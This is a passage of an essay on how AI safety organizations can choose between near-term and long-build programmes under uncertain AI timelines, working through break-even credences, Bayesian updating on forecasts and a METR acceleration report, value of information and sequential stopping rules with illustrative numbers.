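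A review date is useful, but the case for choosing 2028 is weaker. In the first reply to Valentine, a commenter objected that most people with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would not show that they were wrong. Ord's distribution gave about a 90% chance of reaching early 2029 without transformative AI. An organization should base its review date on its own forecast.

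People also make compromises under a deadline that they would otherwise refuse. An organization that expects AI within two years may soften its criticism of a company to keep its access, or support a politician whose other aims it dislikes. Ord argues that taking long timelines seriously means being less willing to compromise one's values for the people who now control companies and governments, since others may be in control by the time it matters. Valentine associates fear with worse behaviour, including deceit about what projects are for. One commenter, replying to Greenblatt's comment on Ord's essay, thinks that Anthropic and other companies use the possibility of short timelines to justify building the most advanced AI themselves, and so push the frontier forward.

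The leaders have to be careful about where they count these losses. The table already includes the lost growth, as part of the 8 that the long-build programme would have achieved. Lost credibility, exhaustion and compromises instead lower the near-term programme's payoff in the later world, which is 4 in the example. That payoff has a large effect on the break-even credence. The numbers below are illustrative, and the loss from switching too late is 8 throughout.

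| Near-term programme's payoff if AI comes later or never | Early error | Break-even credence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 4 (running example) | 4 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.43 |
| −2 | 10 | 0.56 |

The first row is close to Greenblatt's view of how well short-timeline work transfers. The last row describes near-term work that leaves the long-timeline world worse off than doing nothing would, as the critic of Anthropic believes some of it does. An organization with a credence p of 0.35 should switch in the first two rows and stay in the last two. It would therefore learn more from examining how its near-term work could backfire than from arguing over whether p is 0.35 or 0.40.

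### Whether being late is always worse

Many people in AI safety believe it is better to act too early than too late. The simplest version of the argument is that if AI comes soon, short-timeline work has to happen now, and if AI comes late, there will be time for long-timeline work afterwards. Delaney makes a version of this argument but adds that some long-timeline work, such as community building, needs years of effort in sequence and "cannot be speedrun at the end".

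With that qualification, the argument holds only for an organization whose near-term work would make a real difference, would keep much of its value on a long timeline, and would displace only work that can restart later without much loss. A research group with good contacts in AI companies probably fits this description if it would only be postponing a report. A group that would have to close a young fellowship network probably doesn't, because it couldn't make up the lost years later.

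The argument also fails for organizations that can do little on a short timeline. If timelines are short, the new organization with no company contacts would achieve only 3 with the near-term programme, so its cost of switching too late is 3 − 2 = 1. If its other payoffs are the same, its break-even credence is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.80, and it should stay with the long-build programme even on the highest of the November forecasts. Politics can have a similar effect. Delaney notes that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety rules may find it more workable to assume longer timelines.

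A stronger-sounding argument is that lateness could mean human extinction, and that a few wasted years are trivial in comparison. This repeats the mistake of scoring how bad an outcome is instead of how much the organization can change it, since the catastrophe may be nearly as likely either way. Suppose a catastrophe is as bad as losing 1,000 units, again purely as an illustration. The payoffs in the running example then correspond to these reductions in its probability:

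| | Transformative AI within three years | Later or never |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near-term programme | 1.0 percentage point | 0.4 points |
| Long-build programme | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |

Switching too late raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.8 percentage points in one world, and switching too early raises it by 0.4 points in the other. Because both errors can contribute to extinction, a catastrophe ten times as bad would make both costs ten times as large and leave the break-even credence at 1/3. That credence depends on the severity of the catastrophe only if the severity differs between the two worlds.

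Mowshowitz's position shows how a short timeline can be extremely dangerous even when an organization would lose little by switching too late. He has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. Anyone who agrees, and who also thinks their own organization's work would barely improve the odds, should assign that work a low payoff if timelines are short. They might then concentrate on long timelines, a strategy Delaney calls "playing to your outs", after a losing card player who plays as if the next card will be one that could still win the game.

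Mowshowitz doesn't draw this conclusion. He thinks a plan is bad if it presumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it presumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. His answer to the lack of a good plan is that "we need more time", and Lifland and colleagues likewise call for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If an organization could help to bring one about, switching too late might do great harm even though every technical plan for 2027 looks hopeless. The leaders would have to score that work separately from the rest of the near-term programme and remember that its success would make a late arrival more likely, whereas the table treats p as something the organization can't affect.

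People sometimes cite recent forecasts to defend erring on the side of switching early. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated progress. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. However, Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are now shortening their timelines too quickly. Faster AI research inside a company is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but Tadepalli does not think it shows that superintelligence will soon follow.

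Both arguments are about how likely each error is, so they should affect only p. If an organization raises p because forecasters have been too slow, and raises L, the cost of being late, for the same reason, it counts the same evidence twice. Suppose it raises p from 0.20 to 0.30 and doubles L to 16. It would then switch, because the threshold falls from 1/3 to 0.20. If it raised only p, it would not switch, because 0.30 is still below 1/3.

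## Updating on noisy evidence about AI timelines

The leaders can use the break-even credence to see which programme is better at a given p, but they also need to know how far to move p when somebody publishes a new forecast or measurement. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, provides a useful record because it has released new forecasts every few months, usually with reasons, and has moved its dates both later and earlier.

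### Three milestones and four revisions

The group forecasts several milestones, and three of them matter here, from easiest to hardest:

- Automated coder: an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Superhuman AI researcher: an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.
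- Top-expert AI: AI matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, the milestone in Kokotajlo's March distribution.

These are Kokotajlo's medians, except in the last row, which gives what all the authors forecast:

| Published | Automated coder | Superhuman AI researcher | Top-expert AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | | | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | | Late 2030 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | | About mid-2029 |
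| August 2026 | November 2027 | End of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | | Likely in 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Dates are comparable only within a column. August's "November 2027" is for an automated coder and November's "2027" is for an automated researcher, a harder milestone, so the forecast moved earlier even though the dates look similar. Eli Lifland, a co-author, changed his forecast more. In August his median for the automated coder was January 2030, and three months later he thought the harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

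These revisions also had different causes. In December 2025, the group adopted a new model, which put the dates later. An organization that had taken p from the old model should then have replaced that value. One that had taken p from another source had much less reason to change it, because it had learned something about the group's old model but very little about AI.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the causes of the April 2026 revision, only some of which were new evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is how long a task they can complete, measured by the time it would take a person. Newly tested models had continued the fast trend of the previous two years, and METR's revised version of the measure showed a faster trend than the old one. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to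 4. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a steady four-month doubling time, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings).

Opus 4.6 therefore counted once as a point on the trend and again as a reason to lower the bar. Both steps are legitimate if Kokotajlo noticed an ability that the time horizon doesn't measure. If he was impressed because the model could finish long tasks, the second step partly counts the same evidence again.

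In August the medians for the automated coder moved about half a year earlier, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe as a small change. Most of the news was in the methods. Their new favourite extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest form, Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and expected an automated coder to correspond to an uplift of 20:

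log₂(19/1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or May 2028

The present uplift from AI is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study of developers, as roughly a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff survey gave an average of 4. If the other two inputs stay the same, the forecast date for the automated coder is spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04 and autumn 2027 with an uplift of 4, a difference of two and a half years.

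Both sources have known biases. The study probably underestimates uplift, because developers quoted in METR (2026) let their dislike of doing some tasks without AI influence which tasks they chose. Surveys probably overestimate it. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the framing was poor and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. In METR's own survey (2026), the median answer was 3x for how much AI had sped people up, but only 1.4x to 2x for how much more valuable their work had become. A constant bias affects the estimated growth rate less than the estimated level. If staff always exaggerate the excess over 1 by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is still correct, even though the level is wrong.

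Total revenue, another of the August methods, can grow faster simply because the fastest-growing companies become a larger part of it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total would have sped up even if both companies had kept growing at those rates.

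### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The November revision came mainly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied the company's internal figures for benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3, and Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the team was not unanimous.

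The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including every developer's models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

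METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, though Anthropic had no control over METR's conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also disclosed two possible sources of bias. It might lose future access to companies if it criticized the redactions, and one member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic.

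From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Taking 80% of the excess over the old pace gives about the same number (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had assigned a probability of under 4% to an acceleration at least that large by November.

The factor of 1.7 or 2 applies to the whole company's progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works back from it to the speed-up in researchers' labour. Better algorithms are only one input to progress, alongside training compute, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms, because testing ideas takes computing power. If labour and computing power matter equally,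 the speed-up in labour has to be the square of two to three, or four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. That is well above the fourfold speed-up that Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had said would radically shorten its author's timelines. The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power matter equally.

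### What the sceptics doubt

The measurement is open to doubt. At the low end of METR's range the acceleration is 1.3, and if 80% of the excess comes from AI, AI's contribution is 1.24. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so a true value near the low end would not be surprising. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz also concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise the old pace. The acceleration looks continuous only when unreleased models are included. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before late 2025, a return to normal would also look like a speed-up.

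Other doubts are about what the measurement implies. Tadepalli accepts that research has sped up but doubts that superintelligence will soon follow. Mowshowitz thinks people are updating in the right direction but that some have gone too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and objects to treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Benchmark scores on well-specified tasks are also weak evidence about how well AI can do work in which choosing the question is the hard part.

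### How far the report should move p

Suppose the leaders of the invented organization had p = 0.38 before METR published. They ask how probable a report like this would have been in each of their two worlds. All the numbers here are illustrative. They settle on 0.40 in the short world and 0.04 in the later world, which makes the likelihood ratio 10:

(0.38 : 0.62) × (10 : 1) = 3.8 : 0.62, a credence of 0.86

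This takes the measurement at face value. Now suppose there is an even chance that the measurement is uninformative, perhaps because the earlier period was unusually slow or the index tracks the wrong thing. In that case it would read this way 20% of the time regardless of the world. The probability of the report is then:

Short world: 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.30

Later world: 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.12

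The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2.5, and p rises only to about 0.60. Most of the fall comes from the later world, where a false alarm is now much the likeliest explanation of the report. Even a little doubt therefore has a large effect:

| Chance that the measurement is uninformative | Likelihood ratio | New p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 6.8 | 0.81 |
| 25% | 4.4 | 0.73 |
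| 50% | 2.5 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 1.6 | 0.49 |

Doubt about the measurement also limits how strong the evidence can be. Even if a sound measurement could never read this way in the later world, so that the 0.04 became zero, an even chance of an uninformative measurement would keep the ratio at only 0.30/0.10 = 3. The leaders would therefore gain little by arguing about whether 0.04 should be 0.02, and would learn more by finding out whether the historical baseline was normal.

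The forecasters' "under 4%" is the probability of the acceleration across all of their model's possible futures. A likelihood ratio needs a separate probability for each world, so it would be a mistake to take the 0.04 from that figure. If a model gives the short world a 50% chance and the acceleration less than 4% overall, the acceleration has a probability below 8% even in the short world. An observation that was improbable in both worlds is partly a sign that the model is flawed.

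Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that matched the acceleration of 1.7, and got a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. When they also required the runs to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the date moved later. They also tried simpler extrapolations, which mostly ignore any further speed-up, and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The filtered result seems the least trustworthy of these, because it relies on the extreme runs of a model that had just failed to predict the present. Lifland and colleagues looked into why it failed but reached no firm conclusion.

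The near-term programme was already ahead by 0.56 at p = 0.38. Its lead grows to 3.2 at p = 0.60 and 6.3 at p = 0.86. The leaders can disagree a good deal about METR's reliability and still agree about which programme is better, though the size of the lead will matter once they have to pay to switch.

### Counting the same evidence only once

Within a week of METR's publication, the leaders could have read at least five documents pointing the same way. METR published two of them on the same day, drawing on the same access: the assessment itself and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the finding to the public. Cotra and the AI 2027 forecasters then published their reactions. If the leaders gave each document a likelihood ratio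 of 2.5 and multiplied them, the combined ratio would be about 98 and p would be 0.98.

The leaders can multiply the ratios only if each is calculated given the earlier evidence. For the second document, they have to estimate how probable it was in each world *given that the first already existed*. The news story would have appeared in either world once METR had published, so its ratio is 1. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, so the post contains an argument but little new observation. A good argument that the leaders hadn't thought of can still change p by showing them that they misjudged the ratio for METR's report.

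Forecasts are the easiest evidence to count twice, because their probabilities already incorporate other evidence. Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the biggest single source for their November forecast. Leaders who adopt that forecast's probability of 0.50 and then apply METR's likelihood ratio of 2.5 arrive at 0.71, but they have used the report twice. They can avoid this by either starting from their own 0.38 and updating on the METR report, or adopting the November forecast unchanged.

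Partial overlap is more common and harder to handle. Suppose METR repeated the exercise at another company and again found a doubling. If the second report were independent, the combined ratio would be 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. But if the method is uninformative at one company, it is probably uninformative at the other. Assume that the two reports share the same even chance of this, and that otherwise each errs on its own:

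Short world: 0.5 × 0.40² + 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.10

Later world: 0.5 × 0.04² + 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.0208

The combined ratio is 4.8, which raises p to 0.75, compared with 0.79 if the reports were independent. The gap would be wider if the same flaw tended to produce the same false reading at both companies.

Many of the measurements in this debate overlap in this way. Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024 and that METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics. But reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, drove the acceleration in all three, so these metrics largely measure the same event. The same caution applies to the forecasters' August finding that coding uplift, revenue and time horizon all give similar dates.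 Lifland and colleagues found the agreement somewhat encouraging, but each method sets only one input to the same larger model, and any error in the rest of that model affects all three.

New evidence is worth more if it could be wrong for different reasons than the evidence an organization already has. Anthropic stated that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from this that AI coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the inference fails if AI writes longer or worse code. But neither problem would distort a benchmark index, so this estimate overlaps less with METR's main evidence than another benchmark trend would.

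### Updates the leaders can see coming

Before METR published, the leaders should have given a report like this a probability of 0.38 × 0.30 + 0.62 × 0.12, or about 19%. Had the report found no such acceleration, p should have fallen to 0.33. The average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is the credence they started with:

0.188 × 0.605 + 0.812 × 0.328 = 0.38

This holds for anyone who follows Bayes' rule. If the leaders expect next spring's evidence to move them to 0.50 on average, they already have reason to adopt that estimate and should do so now. The rule constrains only the average, so one direction can be much more likely than the other. Here p had an 81% chance of a small fall and a 19% chance of a large rise.

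Mowshowitz's main complaint about the reaction to METR is that people ignored this rule. He asks what they expected a report from inside Anthropic to say. According to Brinsa, Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Mowshowitz, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR published. Suppose these statements had already raised the leaders' p from 0.38 to 0.50, and had made METR's finding fairly likely in both worlds, with a probability of 0.60 in the short one and 0.40 in the later one. The report's likelihood ratio would then have been 1.5, which would have raised p from 0.50 to 0.60. The leaders would still have ended at 0.60, but about half of the rise from 0.38 would have come two months sooner.

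Forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow, which is another reason to move early. In Todd's October 2026 scoring, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in predicting world events) and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and events they expected in six months took six to 18. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems. AI appears to have solved one of those in September 2026, which Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

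Todd traces many of these errors to two habits. The first was forecasting halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, because in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. The second was misreading benchmark curves, on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

An organization that relies on forecasts made in early 2025 should probably shorten them for these reasons, but it is unclear by how much. Dozens of forecasts assumed the slower trend and failed together when the faster one continued, so their misses are closer to one error than to dozens. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment, which are closer to transformative AI than benchmark scores are. Newer forecasts may need no correction. Todd had dropped both habits by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately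 afterwards, so shortening Todd's later forecasts to allow for the earlier errors would correct for them twice.

### Testing a record of credences

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) gives a way to check whether someone's credences move too much, by comparing movement with the reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the credence, so it is greatest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

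Because the expected change in p is zero, the average of the new p² exceeds the old p² by the average squared change. The average of p stays the same, so uncertainty, defined as p − p², falls on average by that same amount, which is the expected movement. People who overreact to weak evidence move a lot without becoming much surer, and over many cases their movement exceeds their reduction in uncertainty.

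Suppose the invented organization's credence followed this path, again with illustrative numbers, as the forecasts came out:

| Date | p | Squared change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 0.45 | |
| December 2025 | 0.27 | 0.0324 |
| April 2026 | 0.35 | 0.0064 |
| August 2026 | 0.38 | 0.0009 |
| November 2026 | 0.60 | 0.0484 |

The test works only if all five values are credences in the same claim. "Within three years" means by April 2028 in the first row and by November 2029 in the last, and a later deadline raises the credence even if nobody learns anything. We therefore assume that all five values refer to arrival by November 2029.

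Movement totals 0.0881. Uncertainty has fallen from 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 to 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, a reduction of 0.0075. Movement is almost 12 times the reduction in uncertainty, which looks like severe overreaction.

But one path proves little, because the two quantities are equal only on average. The last step shows this, since the leaders followed Bayes' rule exactly when they updated on the METR report:

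| Result of the METR report | Probability | New p | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finds this acceleration | 0.188 | 0.605 | 0.0507 | −0.0034 |
| Does not find it | 0.812 | 0.328 | 0.0027 | 0.0153 |
| Average | | 0.380 | 0.0118 | 0.0118 |

The values match on average but not within either row. In the first row, the leaders changed their credence a lot and ended up slightly less certain than before, even though they made no mistake. Movement here is slightly larger than in the path because the final credence in the path is rounded to 0.60.

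To learn anything about how it updates, the organization would need to record its credences over time on many questions that don't all depend on the same news. These could cover company policies, laws, hiring and benchmark results. It could then compare the total movement in its credences with the total reduction in its uncertainty across all the questions.

The fall from 0.45 to 0.27 accounts for more than a third of the path's movement, and it came with the forecasters' new model. The theorem doesn't cover such a change, because it assumes that a person interprets evidence the same way throughout. If the leaders record whether new evidence or a new model caused each change, they can at least tell whether they are overreacting to news or repeatedly revising the model they use to interpret it.

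## Deciding whether more evidence is worth having

The leaders can use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs on evidence they already have. They can also look for more evidence by commissioning a forecast, interviewing people at AI companies or assigning two of their staff to the question for six months. Those staff would otherwise be doing safety work, so the leaders need to estimate roughly what the evidence is worth before they gather it.

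The value of information is the gain in expected payoff from choosing after learning something instead of before. *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) sets out how to calculate it for perfect information, which reveals the true state of the world, and for sample information, which only shifts the probabilities. Sample information is the only kind anyone can get about AI timelines. It is worth collecting only if its value exceeds the cost of getting it.

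### Perfect information and an imperfect signal

Suppose that p is 0.30 and that switching costs nothing. All the numbers for the invented organization are again illustrative. If the leaders choose now, the programmes are worth:

Near-term: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8

Long-build: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.2

They choose the long-build programme and expect 6.2. If a completely reliable source told them the answer first, they would get 10 in the short world and 8 in the later one:

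0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 8.6

Perfect information is therefore worth 2.4. The whole gain comes from the short world, where the organization avoids the late error (0.3 × 8 = 2.4). Raiffa and Schlaifer show that the value of perfect information always equals the expected loss from making the best choice without it. So no timelines research could be worth more than 2.4 to this organization.

A more realistic source of evidence is coding uplift, which Lifland and colleagues favour for their forecasts. The leaders could estimate it every quarter and call the reading "fast" if uplift has grown as quickly as the August forecast assumed, and "slow" otherwise. Suppose the reading is "fast" with probability 0.8 in the short-timeline world and 0.2 in the longer-timeline one.

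| Reading | Chance of this reading | New p | Better programme | Its expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 0.38 | 0.63 | Near-term | 7.79 |
| Slow | 0.62 | 0.10 | Long-build | 7.42 |

The average is 0.38 × 7.79 + 0.62 × 7.42 = 7.56, so the signal is worth 1.36, a little over half as much as perfect information.

The signal can also leave the organization worse off. There is a 24% chance that it correctly indicates "fast" and the organization gains 8 by switching, and a 14% chance that it wrongly indicates "fast" and the organization loses 4 by switching. The other 62% of the time, nothing changes. The expected gain is again 0.24 × 8 − 0.14 × 4 = 1.36.

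The 1.36 may be easier to interpret as staff time. The organization has 60 staff-years over its three-year plan. If payoffs are proportional to effort and the signal arrives immediately, it could spend 18% of that time (1 − 6.2/7.56), or about 11 staff-years, on getting the signal and still break even. METR's team at Anthropic used only about half a staff-year, which suggests that gathering evidence takes far less effort than it could justify. But METR published its report, so everyone else got the evidence without doing the work. An organization should spend staff time only on what it would learn beyond the evidence that others are about to publish.

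### Evidence that cannot change the choice

The "slow" reading cuts p from 0.30 to 0.10, which is a big change of mind, and it is worth nothing. The leaders were going to run the long-build programme anyway. A signal has value only if at least one of its possible readings would change the choice, and whether that is so depends on where p starts:

| p | Best payoff without evidence | Value of perfect information | Value of one reading |
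| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 7.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.30 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 1.36 |
| 1/3 | 6.0 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| 0.50 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 7.6 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| 0.70 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

At Ord's 0.10, a "fast" reading raises p only to 0.31, and at 0.70, a "slow" reading lowers it only to 0.37, so neither crosses the break-even credence of 1/3. Evidence is worth most at 1/3, where the leaders are least sure which programme is better, even though they are least sure about timelines at 0.50. An organization that METR's report had moved to 0.60 would gain less than a quarter as much from the next reading as one still at 0.30.

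The zeros are the values of single readings. Starting from 0.10, two "fast" readings in a row raise p to 0.64, and the pair is worth 0.37. So it would be a mistake to refuse a year of quarterly readings because each reading alone is worth zero.

Ronald Howard found a similar effect in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* (reprinted in Howard and Matheson's 1984 *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*). In his example, a company is bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. Its best bid has an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its costs exactly before bidding would add only 1/96, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96. Learning both would add 29/96, more than the sum of the two separate gains.

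The range of possible rival bids was only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, yet knowledge of the rival bid was worth 27 times as much as knowledge of the cost. Howard explains that the company can do more with knowledge of the bid, because it can then decide whether to win. AI safety organizations probably neglect how much they could do with each piece of information. The date isn't always the most useful thing for them to find out, even though it is their most conspicuous uncertainty. Suppose the near-term programme's payoff of 10 in the short world is the average of two equally likely payoffs, 17 if a particular company adopts the organization's procedures and 3 if it doesn't. At p = 0.30, finding out whether the company will adopt them is worth 0.85, and a few conversations with the company might provide the answer.

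### Programmes that make the evidence unnecessary

Another way to deal with uncertainty about timelines is to find work that does well whether they are short or long. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argues that most timeline updates "simply are not decision-relevant if you have a strong intervention", and that a plan upset by every new forecast is too fragile to be worth pursuing.

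Suppose the invented organization found a third programme worth 9 in the short world and 7.5 in the later one. At p = 0.30 it would be worth 7.95, which is 1.75 more than the long-build programme. That gain is bigger than the gain from the signal, and having the third programme would cut the value of perfect information from 2.4 to 0.65. On these numbers, the leaders should spend their six months looking for the third programme.

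The hard part is establishing whether such programmes exist. Trevor Levin replied to Elmore that narrower timeline estimates would, among other things, help people decide which US administration to prepare for, whether to go to graduate school, and when to spend philanthropic money, and help them judge how much technical research on today's models will carry over. Another commenter pointed out that some of these questions matter for pause campaigners too, because a campaign also has to decide how fast to use its money and people.

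I side with Elmore on small updates and with Levin on large ones. Todd took a similar position when replying in the same discussion. Todd agreed that people shouldn't adjust their plans from month to month, but thought timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reconsider theirs.

### What accurate timelines are worth to a funder

*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to quantify the value of evidence about timelines. It extends Cook and Corlouer's model of how fast funders should spend. A funder divides its credence between two forecasts of AGI, a short one with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039, which came from the prediction website Metaculus. The model calculates the best spending schedule for any such division.

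Cook then changes the credence and compares two payoffs, both judged by the new credence: what the funder gets by keeping the old schedule, and what it gets by adopting the new one. The payoff is the probability that AGI goes well, discounted for time. A second version of the model replaces money with a community's capacity, which it can either build up or use up in what Cook calls a "crunch". These are the results for someone who was certain of the wrong forecast and becomes certain of the right one:

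| Model | Correct forecast | Payoff with the wrong schedule | Payoff with the right schedule | Gain as Cook states it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | Short | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| Money | Medium | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |
| Capacity | Short | 0.113 | 0.134 | 18% |
| Capacity | Medium | 0.148 | 0.217 | 45% |

Cook's summary seems to swap two of these results, so it is safer to quote them from the payoffs. The summary gives a gain of 40% for moving from medium to short timelines and 20% for moving from short to medium. In the payoffs, the move from short to medium has the larger gain. This matches Cook's discussion, which says that the people with most to gain are those who are very confident in short timelines and mistaken. The summary's 40% is presumably a rounded 35%.

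So for this funder, wrongly believing in short timelines is the worse mistake, whereas in the running example the late error is twice as bad as the early one. Both results can be right. Money spent too early stops earning returns, and the loss is larger still for capacity, which grows faster. Cook also warns that the gain from discovering short timelines is probably higher in practice than the model implies. Actual spending in 2022 was below even the medium-timelines schedule, so extra early spending would have been unusually productive.

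Cook found little or no gain when the credence changes by less than ten percentage points, and very little from moving between 40% and 60%. One would expect this when the choice is a matter of degree, because a small change in credence usually calls for a small change in the schedule, and a slightly wrong schedule does almost as well as the best one. A small change can matter more to an organization choosing between two whole programmes. In the running example, a ten-point change is worth nothing if p stays on the same side of 1/3, but it can be worth up to 1.2 if p crosses it.

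The percentages are out of date because the model's inputs come from December 2022, when the medians of 2027 and 2039 were about four or five years and about 16 or 17 years away. A funder deciding now between medians one and twelve years away would have to run the model again, and I don't think it is obvious which mistake would be worse. The other parameters were Cook's guesses. The table assumes a 10% chance that AGI would have gone well had it arrived in 2022, and Cook found the largest gains in a case where that chance was lower.

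### When to stop gathering

Leaders who decide to collect evidence also need a rule for when to stop. They could fix the number of readings in advance, but *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) gives a better rule. The investigator keeps collecting until the total evidence is strong enough to choose, given the risks of error they will accept.

Suppose the leaders will accept a 10% chance of choosing the near-term programme in the later world, and a 10% chance of choosing the long-build programme in the short world. They multiply together the likelihood ratios of the readings as they come in, and stop at one of two boundaries:

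Upper boundary: (1 − 0.10)/0.10 = 9, choose the near-term programme

Lower boundary: 0.10/(1 − 0.10) = 1/9, choose the long-build programme

A "fast" reading has a likelihood ratio of 4 (0.8/0.2) and a "slow" one has a ratio of 1/4, so one of each cancels out. One "fast" reading isn't enough to justify stopping, but two are, with a combined ratio of 16. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as one kind of reading is ahead by two.

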